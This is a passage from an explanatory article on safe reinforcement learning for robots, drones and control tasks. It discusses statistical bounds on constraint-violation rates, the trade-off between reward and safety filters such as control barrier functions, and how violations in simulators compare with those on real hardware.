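| Task | After first phase | After targeted training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| Cart-pole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

Targeted training narrowed the bounds considerably and raised the average reward. But taken literally, the result for the final cart-pole policy means that at least one trajectory in ten contains a violation. Observing no violations in 1,000 trajectories would give an upper bound of 0.7% on the violation rate, at the same confidence and under the simple rule.

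The exact figures also need some caution, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a shorter formula:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k + d - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+d-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

With no violations and one parameter, this gives zero even after a single trajectory, which can't be right. That case matters most for a claim of zero violations.

The method assumes that every initial state is safe and that the strict region lies inside the generous one. It also assumes that trajectories in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. The longer paper calls this last assumption trivial, but worn brakes would violate it. The guarantee applies to one fixed policy and doesn't cover the 200,000 training episodes, which ran without a safety filter.

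### Reading the reward beside the violations

A cart that stays parked never hits the wall, so a violation count means little without the reward. Interpreting the reward requires knowing what a policy earns by ignoring the task and the most that any safe policy could earn.

Yun and colleagues' unicycle task has two reference values for lateral error, that of a vehicle that never leaves the centre line and the lowest possible inside the lane. Four methods had no violations in the tests, but they closed different shares of the gap between these values. CBF-RL with its filter closed 1%, SAC with the large penalty 46%, PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup 56%, and PS2-RL with a learned backup 87%.

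The same trade-off appears in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiment. The reference path extends slightly beyond the permitted box, so staying inside lowers the reward. The highest average return, 229, came from a policy that trained and flew without a filter and broke the limits. Among the filtered policies, raising the correction penalty from 1 to 100 lowered the return from 214 to 202, while the share of training steps with violations stayed at 0.22%.

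### Whether violations in a simulator matter

Even a well-supported claim may concern violations that would have done no harm, because almost all the training described so far took place in simulators, where a crash only means starting a new episode. An engineer could let the agent crash a million times, add a filter to the finished policy and count violations only from then on. The crashes even help the agent learn where danger begins. Yang and colleagues warn that some filters used during training restrict exploration so much that a humanoid never discovers efficient movements. They trained their own humanoid with a filter, but only in simulation, where a fall could not have damaged it.

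This objection is largely right for a robot with a good simulator and a policy that stops learning before deployment. Zero violations during training has little value in itself for such a robot, and its buyer should ask about violations in operation.

The objection is weaker if no adequate simulator exists. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the error in their filter's predictions of a drone's next state. The largest error was 0.02 in simulation and 0.127 on the real drone, though the real flights also used a simpler model and longer time steps, so the hardware doesn't account for all of the increase. A barrier needs a model too, but often a less complete one. For the cart, it needs only a reliable lower limit on the braking strength, whereas a training simulator has to reproduce everything that affects the reward. This advantage is smaller for a walking robot, whose balance depends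 on nearly all of its dynamics.

A second case is a policy that keeps learning after deployment, perhaps to adapt to a heavier load. It has to explore on the real machine, however good the original simulator was. The engineer usually has a safe policy by that point, so counting violations from there, as Luo and Ma do, suits this case.

Filters can also speed up learning, which is useful even when crashes do no harm. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, agents with a filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. However, each step took about five times as long to compute with all the training changes in place, so the method roughly halved the computing time needed to reach the 80% mark but doubled the time needed to reach a return of 200.

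The overhead was much smaller in a slower simulator that included the drone's own software, where standard training steps were only 13% faster. On a real drone, each step lasts one control interval with or without a filter, provided the filter finishes in time. So the gain in learning speed should be most valuable on real drones, where crashes are also most expensive. These figures are for a filter that plans several steps ahead, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a barrier filter can be significantly faster.

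### Evidence from real machines

The most relevant evidence would be violation counts from agents that learned on hardware under a barrier. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator with added noise and randomised dynamics, and only the finished policies flew. Their table for the real flights lists training violations of 2.7% to 11.9% with the filter and 14.3% to 47.7% without it, which are easy to mistake for violations during training on hardware.

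The H1 humanoid's 0.80 violations per second were also measured while running a trained policy. In the same work, the filter eliminated violations on a Kinova Gen3 robot arm, again without changing how the policy was trained. Luo and Ma cite 2019 research by Ohnishi and colleagues that is more relevant to violations during training. It combines reinforcement learning with a hand-built barrier for a brushbot, a small robot that moves on vibrating brushes, but Luo and Ma don't say how many violations occurred.

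The difference between the humanoid and the arm is a reason not to assume that zero violations on one machine means zero on another. Episodes on real hardware are also slow and expensive, which limits how low a risk a violation count can establish. If a robot completes 500 training episodes without a violation, the upper bound on its violation risk is 0.6% per episode, averaged over all the policies it used. Anyone who needs assurance of a lower risk has to rely mainly on the proof, which depends on measurements of the real machine, such as its braking strength under its heaviest load.
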